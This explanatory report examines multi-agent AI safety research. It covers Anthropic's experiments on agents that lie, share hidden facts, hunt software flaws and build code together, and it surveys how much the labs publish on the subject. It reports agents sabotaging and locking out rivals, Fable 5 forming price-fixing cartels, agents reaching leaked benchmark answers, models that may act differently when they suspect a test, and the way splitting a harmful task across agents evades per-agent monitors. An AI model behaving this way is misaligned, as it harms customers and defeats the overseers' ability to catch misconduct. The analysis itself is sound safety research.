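An agent that works with others also has to judge whether to trust what they tell it. In one experiment, a Claude model had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based only on reports from four scouts. The scouts followed a script. Each saw part of the situation, and one lied at a fixed rate about things that affected the decision. The researchers never told the model that a source might be unreliable.

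The scouts' reports overlapped, so the model could catch the liar by comparing them. If one scout reports that a road takes 20 minutes and another reports 40, at least one of them is wrong, but the model can't tell which. If the scout that reported 40 also contradicts a third scout about another road, it becomes the likely liar. Anthropic compared the models with a simple rule that discards a scout's reports once it has contradicted two other scouts, and with another that averages all the reports.

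Newer models generally did better. As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. But having only one liar made the test easier. The LessWrong commentary suggests using 30 to 50 sources and letting some of them agree on a false story. Two scouts that lied together could make an honest scout look like the liar, so a model that had learned to trust the majority might do worse than one that trusted nobody.

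The other experiment required agents to take seriously information that only one of them had. Psychologists call this kind of task a hidden profile. Suppose four people must choose between two job candidates. All four know three strengths of candidate A and one of candidate B. Each also knows one more strength of B that the others don't, so each sees three strengths for A and two for B, and prefers A. If they shared everything, they would see five strengths for B and choose B. Human groups often fail at such tasks because they mostly discuss what everybody already knows.

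Anthropic gave groups of four agents choices of this kind about hiring, investment and buying property, and ran 400 episodes with each model. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time, compared with between 17% and 36% for the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups' errors came from how they shared or used the facts. The weaker groups did worse than the 50% expected from a single coin toss, and usually agreed on the option that the incomplete evidence favoured.

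Anthropic notes that fixing one of these failures could make the other worse. A model trained to distrust unusual claims might catch more liars, but would also be more likely to dismiss the only group member with the decisive fact. People manage this trade-off partly through institutions such as courts, which may give less weight to a witness who stands to gain but also protect one who contradicts everyone else. When two agents meet for the first time, neither usually has a record of the other's reputation.

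### Searching for flaws and building a game

Some work hardly requires agents to depend on each other. The team gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects and review each other's findings. A separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. For comparison, other agents searched assigned parts of the code without communicating.

| | Flaws found by the group | Flaws found by independent agents | Found by both |
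|---|---|---|---|
| **Mythos Preview** | 266 | 21 | 12 |
| **Opus 4.8** | 41 | 14 | 3 |

The gap for Mythos Preview is smaller after accounting for token use and where the agents searched. The group used 27 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and found about 10 flaws per million. The independent agents used 6.5 million tokens and found about 3 flaws per million. But the independent agents had to search the core code, and roughly half of the flaws the group found were outside it. Counting only flaws in the core code, the group found about 5 per million tokens, which Anthropic considers comparable to the independent agents' rate.

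A fairer comparison would let the independent agents choose where to look, as the group could, because that freedom may be the main reason the group did well. Anthropic also calls the methods complementary because they found few flaws in common. That is reasonable for Opus 4.8, where the independent agents added 11 flaws to the group's 41, but less so for Mythos Preview, where they added only 9 to the group's 266.

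The agents in the group also built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and Anthropic expects such groups to outperform independent search in the future. Anderson argues that coordination probably helps more in real attacks than in this test, because an attacker often has to combine several flaws, and many agents working at once can do more before the defenders respond. The same abilities would help a company find its own flaws before attackers do.

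Coordination was harder when agents had to build on each other's work. The team asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to spend 12 hours making a text-based fantasy game. Agents proposed changes to the shared code as pull requests, which then had to be merged. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but few were merged. Many conflicted with each other, and the agents abandoned them.

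Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Anthropic scored each agent's code sharing by averaging the fraction of each file it worked on that others wrote, with more weight on files the agent mostly wrote itself. For example, if an agent wrote 90% of one file and 20% of another, others wrote 10% and 80%, so its score is (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 0.23. Only Sonnet 5 combined a fairly high score with a high rate of merged changes.

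It isn't clear that more sharing is better. Human programmers also divide a project into parts with separate owners to avoid conflicts. The quality of the games doesn't show which approach is better, because all of the games were bad. They didn't run at a speed people could follow, and their interfaces made little sense.

Some groups had instructions to form particular teams, and others had one agent as chief executive, but neither change made much difference. According to the yage.ai critique, the chief executive had no real power because it couldn't cancel work or control a budget. The experiment therefore gives little reason to doubt that a coordinating program with those powers could help. A coordinator that assigned only one language would have prevented the turf war.

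### Does coordination follow from intelligence or alignment?

Anthropic concludes that coordination "doesn't naturally emerge from stronger intelligence nor alignment at the individual level", but its results partly contradict the claim about intelligence. Mythos 5, the most capable model tested, made the most truces, caught the liar most reliably and was the only model whose groups usually found the hidden facts. Anthropic also writes that performance on the hidden-fact task increased with intelligence.

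Other results support Anthropic's view. Mythos Preview was more capable than Sonnet 5 in most respects, but Sonnet 5 made more truces and shared code better. Greater skill also helped agents win by force. The Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace, which a less skilful agent might not have managed. Even a very capable group did worse on the hidden-fact task than a single agent that had all the facts.

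Hammond and colleagues predicted in a 2025 survey that more capable agents would miscoordinate less but might fight more. The hidden-fact task fits the first prediction, because all four agents shared the goal of finding the right answer. The turf war fits the second less well. The oldest models had the most trouble ending it. Newer models could do more damage but usually settled sooner.

A comparison of six models can't show whether greater intelligence or some other change between versions caused the improvement. Anthropic may have given the later models more practice with other agents. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains Claude to work with helper agents, as OpenAI does with its models, but Anthropic hasn't confirmed this. If such practice explains the improvement, coordination came from training aimed at it rather than emerging by itself, and Anthropic's conclusion would be right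 even though its smartest model did best.

The claim about individual alignment has better support, some of it from outside the August study. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic had another AI system test its behaviour in about 2,900 sessions, covering misuse, deception and other problems. Mythos 5 behaved about as well as Opus 4.8 and slightly worse than Mythos Preview. It was also somewhat more willing than Opus 4.8 to take reckless actions to reach a user's goal. In the turf war, however, Mythos 5 made more truces than either of the other two models, which the single-model results would not have predicted.

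A model's willingness to cooperate can also be harmful. Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying network as Mythos 5 with added safeguards, formed cartels in most of Andon Labs' business simulations. Willingness to make agreements like those that ended the turf wars may be related to willingness to fix prices, though no one has tested this. Training a model to coordinate better could therefore harm customers in some settings, even if it helps users in others.

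Anthropic's more specific explanation is that all the models understand in the abstract that a source may have its own interests and that agreement isn't proof, but they aren't disposed to act on this without a reminder. Fish and colleagues found something similar in pricing agents, which knew that undercutting sells more but rarely did it. Anthropic could test its explanation by adding one sentence to the hidden-fact task, telling each agent to state what only it knows. If the weaker groups then did nearly as well as Mythos 5, that would show they had the ability and needed only the reminder.

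### What limits the results

The researchers created the conflict by giving the agents contradictory orders and the power to act against each other. For *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*, TechRadar asked security specialists, most from companies that sell security products, about the experiment. One of them, Seemant Sehgal of BreachLock, calls conflict under those conditions a "foreseeable outcome". Several of the specialists recommend giving each agent only the access its task requires. Without administrator rights, the agents could still have overwritten each other's work, but locking each other out would have been much harder.

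The yage.ai critique adds that contradictory orders and unrestricted access rarely occur together in normal use. It concludes that the experiment can show how such a conflict develops but not how often one will occur. That seems right, and it applies to the 98% figure as well. But the accident with the mathematics agents shows that agents can come into conflict without contradictory orders. Their only reason to compete was that they shared files and a limit on requests.

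The experiment also can't show how much of the sabotage came from ignorance. A human programmer whose work kept disappearing would probably ask colleagues about it, but these agents had no list of colleagues and no way to message them. To test this, Anthropic could run the same task with a message channel, or tell each agent at the start that others might be working on the program. If the sabotage then largely disappeared, better information would matter more than a change in the models' character.

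Every agent in these experiments was a Claude model. Anthropic expects agents in the wider world to behave less alike, since they will have different histories and many will run on other companies' models. That should reduce the problems caused by identical choices, but it could make truces harder, because an agent can partly predict how a copy of itself will respond. The study doesn't show whether Mythos 5 would reach a truce as often with GPT-6 Astra or Gemini on the other machines.

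The agents may also have behaved better because they suspected a test. According to Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5 is somewhat more likely than many recent Claude models to consider whether it is being tested. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed that suspicion inside the model, its behaviour in their main single-model tests did not change dramatically. The August study does not report trying this with its agents, and a strange server with two unexplained rivals could easily look like a test.

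Anthropic designed the experiments, chose the examples and published the results itself, in a blog post without a technical appendix or code. Some results also rest on less data than others. The turf war had 120 runs per model and the hidden-fact task had 400 episodes, but the job queue figures come from a single run. Publishing unflattering results about its own products gives Anthropic some credibility, but the results also support its case that the field needs more such research, so outside checks would still be valuable.

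### Related work by others

No outside group appears to have repeated the turf-war experiment. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) comes closest. It studies agents working in the same code without a central coordinator, sent by principals who may not know about each other and whose instructions may conflict. The agents can send messages and can also infer what others want from the history of changes, as a human programmer might. In most earlier studies of communication between coding agents, the agents were told they were teammates, which removed the main difficulty Claude faced.

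*SCARCE* (2026) is the closest study to Anthropic's job queue experiment. Its coding agents had private deadlines and budgets and had to negotiate for time on one shared machine. Over a series of tasks, they developed rules for deciding who got access. Anthropic's agents, which had no way to negotiate, flooded their queue. The two results support Anthropic's suggestion of a forum, although the tasks differed too much for a direct comparison.

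*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to gather data for a literature review. The data source limited requests, for example to 60 a minute, and an older background program also depended on it. The model used so much of the allowance that the other program got nothing. Because that was an ordinary program that could not retaliate or negotiate, the test shows that a model may take all of a shared resource, but not how a conflict between two agents would escalate.

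Outsiders would have some difficulty repeating Anthropic's most striking result. In June, the company offered Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. Fable 5 is more widely available, but its safeguards redirect some requests about computer security to Opus 4.8. If a fight between agents triggered those safeguards, the researchers would be testing Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5. They could still repeat the experiment using Opus 4.8 from the start, or put Opus 4.8 on a server with another company's model.

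## How much multi-agent safety research the labs have published

Anthropic's August study stood out partly because the large labs had published so little research of that kind. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024, and sorted the 80 they found by topic. None was mainly about multi-agent safety.

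Delaney and colleagues counted a paper only if it appeared on a lab's website or its first author listed a lab as an affiliation. The paper also had to be relevant to "safe AI development", which they define as building systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. They searched the labs' websites by hand and used a program to search the main machine-learning preprint server for papers with certain safety-related words in their titles. They then read each candidate's title and abstract, and the rest of the paper if they were unsure.

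They drew up 11 categories from earlier research agendas and conversations with experts, and put each paper in the one that fitted best. Improving human feedback had 31 papers, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a neural network) had 19, robustness had 10 and safety evaluations had 9. Five smaller categories contained the other 11 papers. The remaining two categories, multi-agent safety and control, had no papers. Control means limiting the harm an AI system can do even if it is working against its developer.

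Delaney and colleagues assigned each paper to only one category, so their count can understate research on a subject that overlaps with others. They discuss debate under the human feedback category, although the method has two models argue before a human judge and would fail if the models colluded. The same category includes a paper on "prover-verifier games", in which one model learns to write solutions that another can check. A count of zero therefore means that no paper had multi-agent safety as its main subject, though some of the 80 papers may still have had two models interacting.

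### Papers that the search missed

The first version of the study left out some relevant papers because of faults in the code. Delaney and colleagues finished a corrected version on 25 September 2024, and the figures above come from that version.

A month later, Arthur Conmy of DeepMind's interpretability team commented that the corrected search still missed about half of DeepMind's interpretability work from the period. He was writing on the forum LessWrong, where Stein-Perlman (2024) had shared the study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Conmy listed three missing papers, two more that would count under a broad definition, and two blog posts he considered as good as some updates the study had counted for Anthropic.

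Delaney replied that both searches had failed to find most of the missing papers because their titles lacked the search terms and DeepMind's website didn't link to them. He agreed that this was a limitation, but declined to add the papers because that would treat the companies inconsistently. He also let each company decide what counted as a paper, so he included Anthropic's updates, which the company labeled as papers on its website, but not DeepMind's blog posts.

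That is a fair way to compare companies, but it makes a count of zero hard to interpret. If the search had an even chance of finding any given paper, as Conmy's estimate suggests for interpretability, it would miss all of three multi-agent safety papers one time in eight, and all of ten only about one time in a thousand. On that assumption, the labs might have published a few such papers, but not dozens. The true number could be higher, because papers about games and cooperation are especially likely to have titles without safety terms.

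Delaney and colleagues wrote that their count of zero understates what the labs were doing, and gave examples from DeepMind. The second version of Melting Pot, DeepMind's set of tests for tendencies such as cooperation among several agents, came out within the period, but its title, "Melting Pot 2.0", contained none of the search terms. DeepMind employees had also contributed to papers on cooperation and social norms among agents, and the lab had a team called "Game Theory and Multi-Agent". The team did not describe its work in terms of safety or large-scale risks, though Delaney and colleagues thought some of it was relevant.

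Melting Pot can be considered safety research because it tests abilities that matter for preventing conflict, including some that the Concordia contest later tested in language models. But a lab can study cooperation in simulated games for years without checking whether the models it sells would cooperate. DeepMind clearly had expertise in studying cooperation, but the 2024 count suggests that it and the other labs had not yet used such expertise much in work they called safety.

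Labs also don't publish all their research. Delaney and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that a safety technique may help competitors build more capable systems, and that writing a paper takes effort. They tried to allow for this by analysing the labs' incentives as well as counting papers. Labs may well have done unpublished work on multi-agent safety too, but outsiders can't check or build on it.

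### Lab researchers as co-authors

The first-author rule also leaves out lab researchers' contributions to papers led by people elsewhere. The 2025 survey of multi-agent risks had 44 authors, of whom seven gave Google DeepMind as an affiliation, one gave Anthropic, one gave Meta and none gave OpenAI. The survey came out after the period that Delaney and colleagues studied, but it would have failed their authorship test anyway because its first author, Hammond, worked at the Cooperative AI Foundation and Oxford. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* would also have failed because its first author, Dafoe, was then at Oxford. Either paper could have qualified only by appearing on a lab's website.

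The count of seven DeepMind names out of 44 also exaggerates the company's part in the survey. Hammond and colleagues grouped their names roughly by contribution. Two of the seven, Edward Hughes and Joel Leibo, were among the major contributors, and the other five were advisers, two of whom also held university posts. A note on the first page says that being listed does not imply the support of a person's employer. The list shows that some people at DeepMind took the subject seriously enough to work on it, but not that DeepMind decided to study it.

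### The same gap at academic conferences

A 2026 count of conference papers suggests that few researchers outside the labs were working on multi-agent safety. Finding no papers from the labs is therefore weaker evidence about them than it would be if many others had worked on the subject. The 2026 count covers all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences: ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026, and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each title and abstract, decided whether the paper was about AI safety, and assigned each safety paper one of 17 topics.

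The model classed 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety. Of these, 45 were about multi-agent safety, which is 1.9% of the safety papers and less than 0.1% of all the papers. By comparison, 657 papers were about interpretability.

Most of these safety papers came from universities and other research groups outside the labs. Google DeepMind is named on 107 of them, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Even with no overlap, these make up only about a tenth of the total.

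If each of the labs' 80 papers had had the same 1.9% chance of being about multi-agent safety, the expected number would have been about 1.5, and the chance of finding none would have been 0.981⁸⁰, or about 21%. Finding none is therefore weak evidence that the labs neglected the subject more than everyone else did. It is just as consistent with the whole field having worked mostly on single models.

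This comparison is rough because the counts cover different years. About 91% of the conference safety papers date from 2024 or later, while the count of lab papers stops in July 2024. The published totals also don't show when the 45 multi-agent papers appeared. If most of them came out in 2025 and 2026, university researchers may have published even less on the subject in the earlier period than 1.9% suggests.

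The conference count also misses much of the work because it leaves out workshops, preprints, reports and blog posts. This excludes the 2025 survey and most of the Center on Long-Term Risk's output. Economists published the main studies of price collusion in economics journals, and Oesterheld and Conitzer presented safe Pareto improvements at a conference on multi-agent systems. The count probably misses a larger share of multi-agent safety research than of interpretability research, because multi-agent work draws on game theory and economics.

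Using a language model to sort papers adds further errors. Delaney and colleagues wisely used one only to check their categories. In the discussion under Stein-Perlman's post, Conmy pointed out two papers that GPT-4o had put under interpretability, and Delaney replied that the researchers had already moved both to other categories. Nobody could check 55,794 papers that way. The model that sorted them put 53,466 outside AI safety, and if just 0.1% of those were about multi-agent safety, the total would rise from 45 to about 98. The model's reasoning for each safety paper is public, so readers can check those decisions.

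Both counts give a minor paper the same weight as an influential one. Ryan Greenblatt, who later helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, commented under Stein-Perlman's post that counting papers was not a good strategy for comparing research inside and outside the labs. The objection is especially strong for a subject this small, because one experiment that changed how a lab tests its agents would matter more than doubling the count of 45.

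### What the labs have published since 2024

In August and early September 2026, all three labs published accounts of how groups of their agents behave. Google DeepMind's paper on cheating among mathematics agents would clearly meet the 2024 criteria if the period were longer, because the lab's own researchers wrote it and it is plainly about safety. Anthropic's August study is a blog post, so it would count only if Anthropic listed it as a paper. OpenAI's incident report is an important source but not evidence of a planned research programme.

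Between the 2024 count and that summer, the labs mostly took part in work that others led. DeepMind helped organise the Concordia contest, and one of its researchers co-wrote the study of fishing agents that elect a leader. Neither would necessarily count as lab research under the first-author rule. The count of zero is out of date, but a handful of publications in a few weeks, one of them forced by an accident, doesn't yet show that the labs will keep publishing on the subject.

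### Teams of agents in system cards

System cards are a better guide than papers to what a lab checks before it releases a model. Anderson wrote in August 2026 that Vending-Bench Arena was the only multi-agent evaluation in any system card, apart from some basic capability tests in the card for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's cards show that such tests began before Opus 5.

| System card | Test with several agents | What it examined |
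|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Team search | Capability |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Team search of the web (BrowseComp) | Capability |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Team search and team programming (ProgramBench) | Capability |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Vending-Bench Arena | Conduct towards competitors |
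| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Team search and team programming | Capability |

The statement is wrong about when capability tests started, but its main point holds for these cards. Only the Arena tested how a model treats agents with other interests. The statement also implies that OpenAI's and Google's cards contained no multi-agent tests, which should be treated with some caution because Anderson overlooked tests in three of Anthropic's cards.

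The card for Opus 5 describes what the capability tests involve. In one arrangement, Anthropic gave a team of 5 or 10 copies of the model the same task and tools, and let them message each other. One copy led the team and submitted the answer if one was needed. In another, a lead agent could create, instruct and delete helpers. Each helper saw only its instructions and not the original task, but could message the lead and the other agents.

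On BrowseComp, which asks agents to find obscure facts on the web, the team of 10 answered 93.6% of the questions correctly, 3.1 percentage points more than the best single agent. ProgramBench gives agents a compiled program and its documentation, and asks them to write code that behaves the same way. A team of 5 wrote code that passed 60% of the hidden tests on average, and reached that level 2.2 times as fast as a single agent. The team cost more to run because its agents together used more tokens.

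The copies all had the same goal, so these tests could reveal miscoordination but hardly any conflict. Even miscoordination would show up only as a lower score or a longer wait. On BrowseComp, a team of 5 was 5.6 times as fast as a single agent with a larger token budget, and a team of 10 was 5.9 times as fast. The five extra agents may have repeated work the others were already doing, as Claude agents often did in the August study, but measures of score, time, tokens and cost can't show whether they did.

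Capability tests can still produce evidence that matters for safety. In the card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic corrected its BrowseComp scores after an improved check found cases in which agents had reached the answer in an unintended way. The check flagged 11 cases for the team of agents and 3 for the best single agent. When Anthropic blocked the leaked answers and reran the team's 11 questions, the team still got 8 right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. A safety test would also check whether one agent had found a leaked answer and passed it to the rest, as happened with the false proofs in DeepMind's run. The team's higher number of flagged cases doesn't prove that this happened, because several agents also search more pages than one.

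### The Arena as a safety test

In the June card, Anthropic put the Arena results in its alignment assessment, which covers whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Andon Labs told the agents that all but the most profitable would be shut down after a year. An ordinary business owner would put much less pressure on an assistant, so the results show what the model may do when pushed rather than how often it will fix prices in ordinary business use.

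The card describes behaviour that would be hard to see in a test with no rivals. Fable 5 planned to make a competitor depend on it for wholesale supplies so that it could control the competitor's prices. But it refused to commit insurance fraud, even under pressure and in a simulation. This suggests it treated some offences as more acceptable than others, a difference that a single score for honesty or lawfulness would not show.

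Anthropic's next card, for Opus 5, is dated 24 July and has no section on Vending-Bench. It describes Opus 5 as the company's most aligned model to date on its automated audit of behaviour. By 3 August, TechRepublic had reported that the model broke agreements and ignored refunds in Andon Labs' simulation. The results may have come too late for the card, and an audit and a business contest measure different things. Even so, the card's sections cover how well copies of Opus 5 work as a team but not how the model treats a competitor.

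In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues claimed that developers test AI systems in isolation, for both capability and safety. Within nine months, Anthropic was reporting capability results for teams of agents. A company that sells teams of agents needs to know whether they work faster than one agent, and its customers will want to know too. Safety tests with several independent agents have been slower to start and less regular.

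### Risk frameworks and monitoring

A lab's safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, sets out which dangers the lab will look for and what it will do if it finds them. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic says its risk assessment "begins with capability evaluations of individual models". For chemical and biological weapons, for example, it asks whether a model could give significant help to people with basic technical training. That question doesn't directly cover a plan that splits the work between one company's careful model and another's careless one, as in the insecure-code experiment.

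The policy leaves some room for a wider view because, besides a card for each model, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports that cover all its models, the threats they pose and the safeguards against them. Dangers from interaction among agents would fit more naturally in these reports than in the cards. Anderson writes that the August 2026 Risk Report recognises that a model may misbehave only in certain situations, and he finds its judgement of present risk broadly reasonable. But he thinks it underestimates the chance that many instances will misbehave at once, and he expects its arguments to weaken as labs train more agents together.

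Monitoring has a similar gap. As far as Anderson knows, every current monitoring system reads one agent's record at a time. He cites work by Makins and colleagues showing that this fails when somebody divides a harmful task among several agents, because each record can look harmless. A monitor would have to combine the records to see the whole task. This is possible inside one company but much harder when the agents belong to different companies.

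### Money and staff

Google DeepMind has the clearest record of funding external multi-agent safety research. It is one of the four partners in the $10 million funding call of June 2026, which opened a month before the Hugging Face attack, so at least one lab was already supporting the subject before the incident made it urgent. The three labs had also helped fund an economics paper on price collusion by language models, a much smaller commitment.

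There is less evidence about hiring. Akbir Khan did most of his work on Hammond and colleagues' 2025 survey while at the Cooperative AI Foundation, but the published survey lists him at Anthropic. Dafoe had moved to DeepMind some years before. Both knew the subject, but their moves don't show that the labs hired them to work on it. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues noted that Dafoe and Dario Amodei sat on the foundation's board, and took this as a sign that the labs' leaders cared more about multi-agent risks than their publications suggested. However, serving on a board takes a few days a year, far less than the researchers, computing power and time before a release that a team needs to run experiments like Anthropic's.

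## Why the labs engaged slowly

Senior people at the labs had known about multi-agent risks since at least 2020, and the labs had far more money and computing power than most researchers studying those risks. The main lines of research differ in who carried them out, what they needed from a lab, and whether a lab used them.

| Work | Who did it | What it needed from a lab | Known cost | Use by a lab |
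|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats, bargaining and safe Pareto improvements, from 2020 | Center on Long-Term Risk and university researchers | Nothing | The center budgeted $3.75 million for all its work in 2024 | None visible |
| Concordia contest, 2024 | Cooperative AI Foundation, Google DeepMind and universities | A small Google model | Not published | DeepMind helped to organise it |
| Fishing games, from 2024 | Mostly universities | Access to released models | Not published | A DeepMind researcher co-wrote one follow-up |
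| Price-fixing by language models, from 2024 | Economists | Access to released models | Not published, but three labs contributed | Anthropic ran its own pricing game in 2026 |
| Survey of multi-agent risks, 2025 | Lewis Hammond and 43 co-authors | Access to released models | Not published | DeepMind joined the foundation's $10 million funding call in 2026 |
| Vending-Bench Arena, 2026 | Andon Labs | Access to new models | Not published | Anthropic put results in a system card |
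| Copying of cheats, 2026 | A Harvard researcher | Access to six frontier models | Not published | None visible |
| Inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, 2026 | Staff of METR and Redwood Research | Transcripts and the agents' messages | Six days at OpenAI, unpaid | OpenAI opened its records after the attack |
| Conflicts among Claude agents, 2026 | Anthropic | Its own models | Not published | The lab did the work itself |

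The inquiry was the only work that depended on records held solely by a lab. Cost is harder to judge because few groups published their costs, but it is unlikely to have stopped a lab. An Anthropic researcher ran 16 agents for two weeks for about $20,000.

Labs seem to have used outside work most readily when it came as a test they could run on their current models. The Arena appeared in a system card within months of attracting attention. Safe Pareto improvements go back to an idea from 2016, and no lab has visibly used them. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, and the older work was also at a disadvantage because it came before there were language-model agents to apply it to.

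### Where DeepMind drew the line

The simplest explanation is that the labs had not yet made single models safe and gave that work priority. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) shows how one lab reasoned. It describes Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that does at least as well as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

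The plan distinguishes four kinds of risk. In misuse, a user sets the AI to do harm. In misalignment, the AI knowingly does harm that its developer didn't intend. With a mistake, the AI does harm without realising it. Structural risks come from interactions among people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls would not be enough to prevent them.

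DeepMind's plan covers only misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues leave out mistakes because they expect ordinary engineering practices, such as testing and gradual release, to make severe ones unlikely. They make no such claim about structural risks, which they leave out because the category is so large, each risk often needs its own solution, and a developer can rarely create the new norms or institutions that a solution requires.

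Time was another consideration. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that very powerful AI will exist by 2030, so they prefer safety measures that a lab can quickly add to its existing training methods. A lab can add a monitor to its own model within a month, but it can't enact a treaty or a liability law by itself. They also argue that their work will indirectly help with structural risks, because if developers learn to train a model towards any target, governments can set targets that serve society as a whole.

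This division of labour is sensible, but it covers less of multi-agent safety than it seems to. The data-sharing dilemma between two cars is a structural problem by DeepMind's definition, because a car that shares data alone only makes itself worse off. The Hugging Face attack doesn't meet that definition, because nearly all the agents ran on one unreleased model, and OpenAI could have prevented the attack by changing that model or its controls. Even a cartel of two shops may fall outside the definition, since it collapses if either shop's agent refuses to take part. A lab could leave all structural risks to others and still have good reason to test how its own agents behave in groups.

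It would also need such tests for the part of the plan it kept. Shah and colleagues expect people to need help from AI systems to supervise models more capable than humans. This defence against misalignment fails if the supervising system colludes with the one it is checking.

DeepMind knew about structural risks when it left them out of the plan. Allan Dafoe, one of the plan's 30 authors, had led the 2020 paper on cooperative AI and helped develop the concept of structural risk. The plan's chapter on the benefits of AI even recommends Concordia, the simulation used in the 2024 contest, to social scientists for studying misinformation, financial markets and the evolution of cooperation.

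### Were interacting agents too rare?

In December 2023, Hammond told a workshop on AI safety that there were not yet many advanced multi-agent systems. As late as August 2026, Anthropic wrote that true multi-agent systems were "still in their infancy". Before about 2025, a lab testing groups of agents would have had to guess what the groups would do and whom they would meet.

Much of the problem was also hard to see in the first products with several agents. Anthropic observes that agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, sending it a clear instruction and getting back a result. They do much worse as equals with their own goals and nobody in charge. A company that sold a lead agent with a few helpers would therefore have seen little of the trouble that appeared in the turf war.

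But labs did study other dangers that were still rare. Shah and colleagues argue that a developer has to prepare for severe harms before there is clear evidence that a model can cause them. Delaney and colleagues' 2024 count included three lab papers on whether AI systems seek power, although there were few real examples of that either. Economists tested GPT-4 in a simulated market before pricing agents became common, and any of the labs could have done this at least as easily. Rarity is a better explanation for the low priority of research on interactions among AI agents than for why Delaney and colleagues found no lab papers on it.

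### Reputation, regulation and usefulness

Delaney and colleagues also considered how each kind of safety research might benefit a company's reputation, its ability to meet regulations and the usefulness of its products. They left out leaders' values because they couldn't tell which research those values would lead a company to favour.

The labs saw little reputational gain in working on multi-agent safety. If one model fails, the public knows whom to blame, but a failure that emerges from several companies' systems may have no obvious culprit. Regulators have the same difficulty, since it is hard to write a rule without knowing who should obey it. The labs' only incentive to do the research was to make their products more useful, because customers will want agents that can deal with other agents.

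An example with invented numbers shows how divided blame weakens the incentive to test. Suppose that agents from four companies will together cause losses of 100, and that any one of the companies could prevent this with a test costing 30. A company that expected to bear the whole loss would pay for the test. If each expects to bear a quarter, the test saves the company that pays for it only 25, so none pays and each loses 25. This is a social dilemma, because each would have lost only 7.50 if they had shared the cost.

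Rival labs might even have trouble agreeing to share this research. Delaney and colleagues note that joint research by rival developers could raise antitrust concerns and expose trade secrets. But the law allows some cooperation that benefits the public, such as setting standards, and leading labs already work together on safety through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A lab can also test its model against a rival's released model by paying for access. It needs the rival's help mainly to test unreleased models or to change how both companies' agents behave.

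The forecast from this analysis was partly right. Delaney and colleagues expected multi-agent safety to become more relevant as companies built more autonomous agents, but they didn't expect the incentives to shift strongly. Anthropic's system cards fit this forecast, because they reported tests of how well teams of agents perform before tests of how agents behave towards competitors.

Incentives don't predict the labs' research very well in general, though. Interpretability was the second most common subject in the count, although its benefits to products were indirect and few customers would notice progress in it. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's values and history may be the reason. A lab can do a lot of research on a subject with weak commercial appeal if influential people there care about it.

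Control, the effort to limit the harm that a misaligned model can do, is an even better comparison, because a lab adopted it despite weak incentives. It too had no papers in the count. It had little publicity value, no regulation called for it, and it improved products only by letting a company use models it couldn't fully trust. The idea was also new and developed largely by outsiders. Yet by April 2025 DeepMind had made control the second of its two lines of defence against misalignment, in the same plan that left out structural risks.

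Differences between the two subjects may explain this. A company can apply control to its own model without anyone's permission. Researchers had also worked out control procedures that it could copy, such as having a weaker but trusted model screen a stronger model's code. In 2024, multi-agent safety had plenty of research problems and theories but few such procedures.

### Harm that belongs to no one company

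The labs' 2026 studies support the view that responsibility affects which problems labs study. Anthropic tested Claude with Claude, DeepMind tested Gemini with Gemini, and nearly all the agents in OpenAI's accident ran on one of its own research models. In each case a single company could cause the problem, would get the blame and could change the model. Outsiders did most of the published work that mixed different companies' agents, including the Arena.

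Existing duties reinforce this pattern, because labs' system cards and risk assessments start from one company's models. Agents from two companies could cause an accident together even if each had passed every test.

This explanation best fits the lack of joint tests. It doesn't explain why the labs took so long to study groups of their own agents, which required nobody else's cooperation. A better explanation for that delay is that such groups were rare and the labs gave priority to single models.

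The way the labs were organised may also have slowed them. In a 2021 post, Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, complained that few people studied both threats to human survival from AI and groups of learning agents. He pointed out that Joel Leibo, one of DeepMind's experts on multi-agent learning and a co-author of the 2020 paper, was not on the company's safety team. If the safety team decides what to test before a release, experts elsewhere in the company may have little influence on that decision.

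### Theory and the concern with suffering

Labs may have found the Center on Long-Term Risk's early work easy to set aside because it was theoretical and came from people who gave special weight to preventing extreme suffering. A reviewer of the center's 2020 agenda made a similar point about its ethics.

The center's later experience suggests that the kind of work mattered more to the labs than the ethics behind it. The center says that OpenAI and Anthropic followed up its research into emergent misalignment, which consisted of experiments on language models that a lab could repeat the same week. Safe Pareto improvements, by contrast, depend on abilities that nobody has shown in current models.

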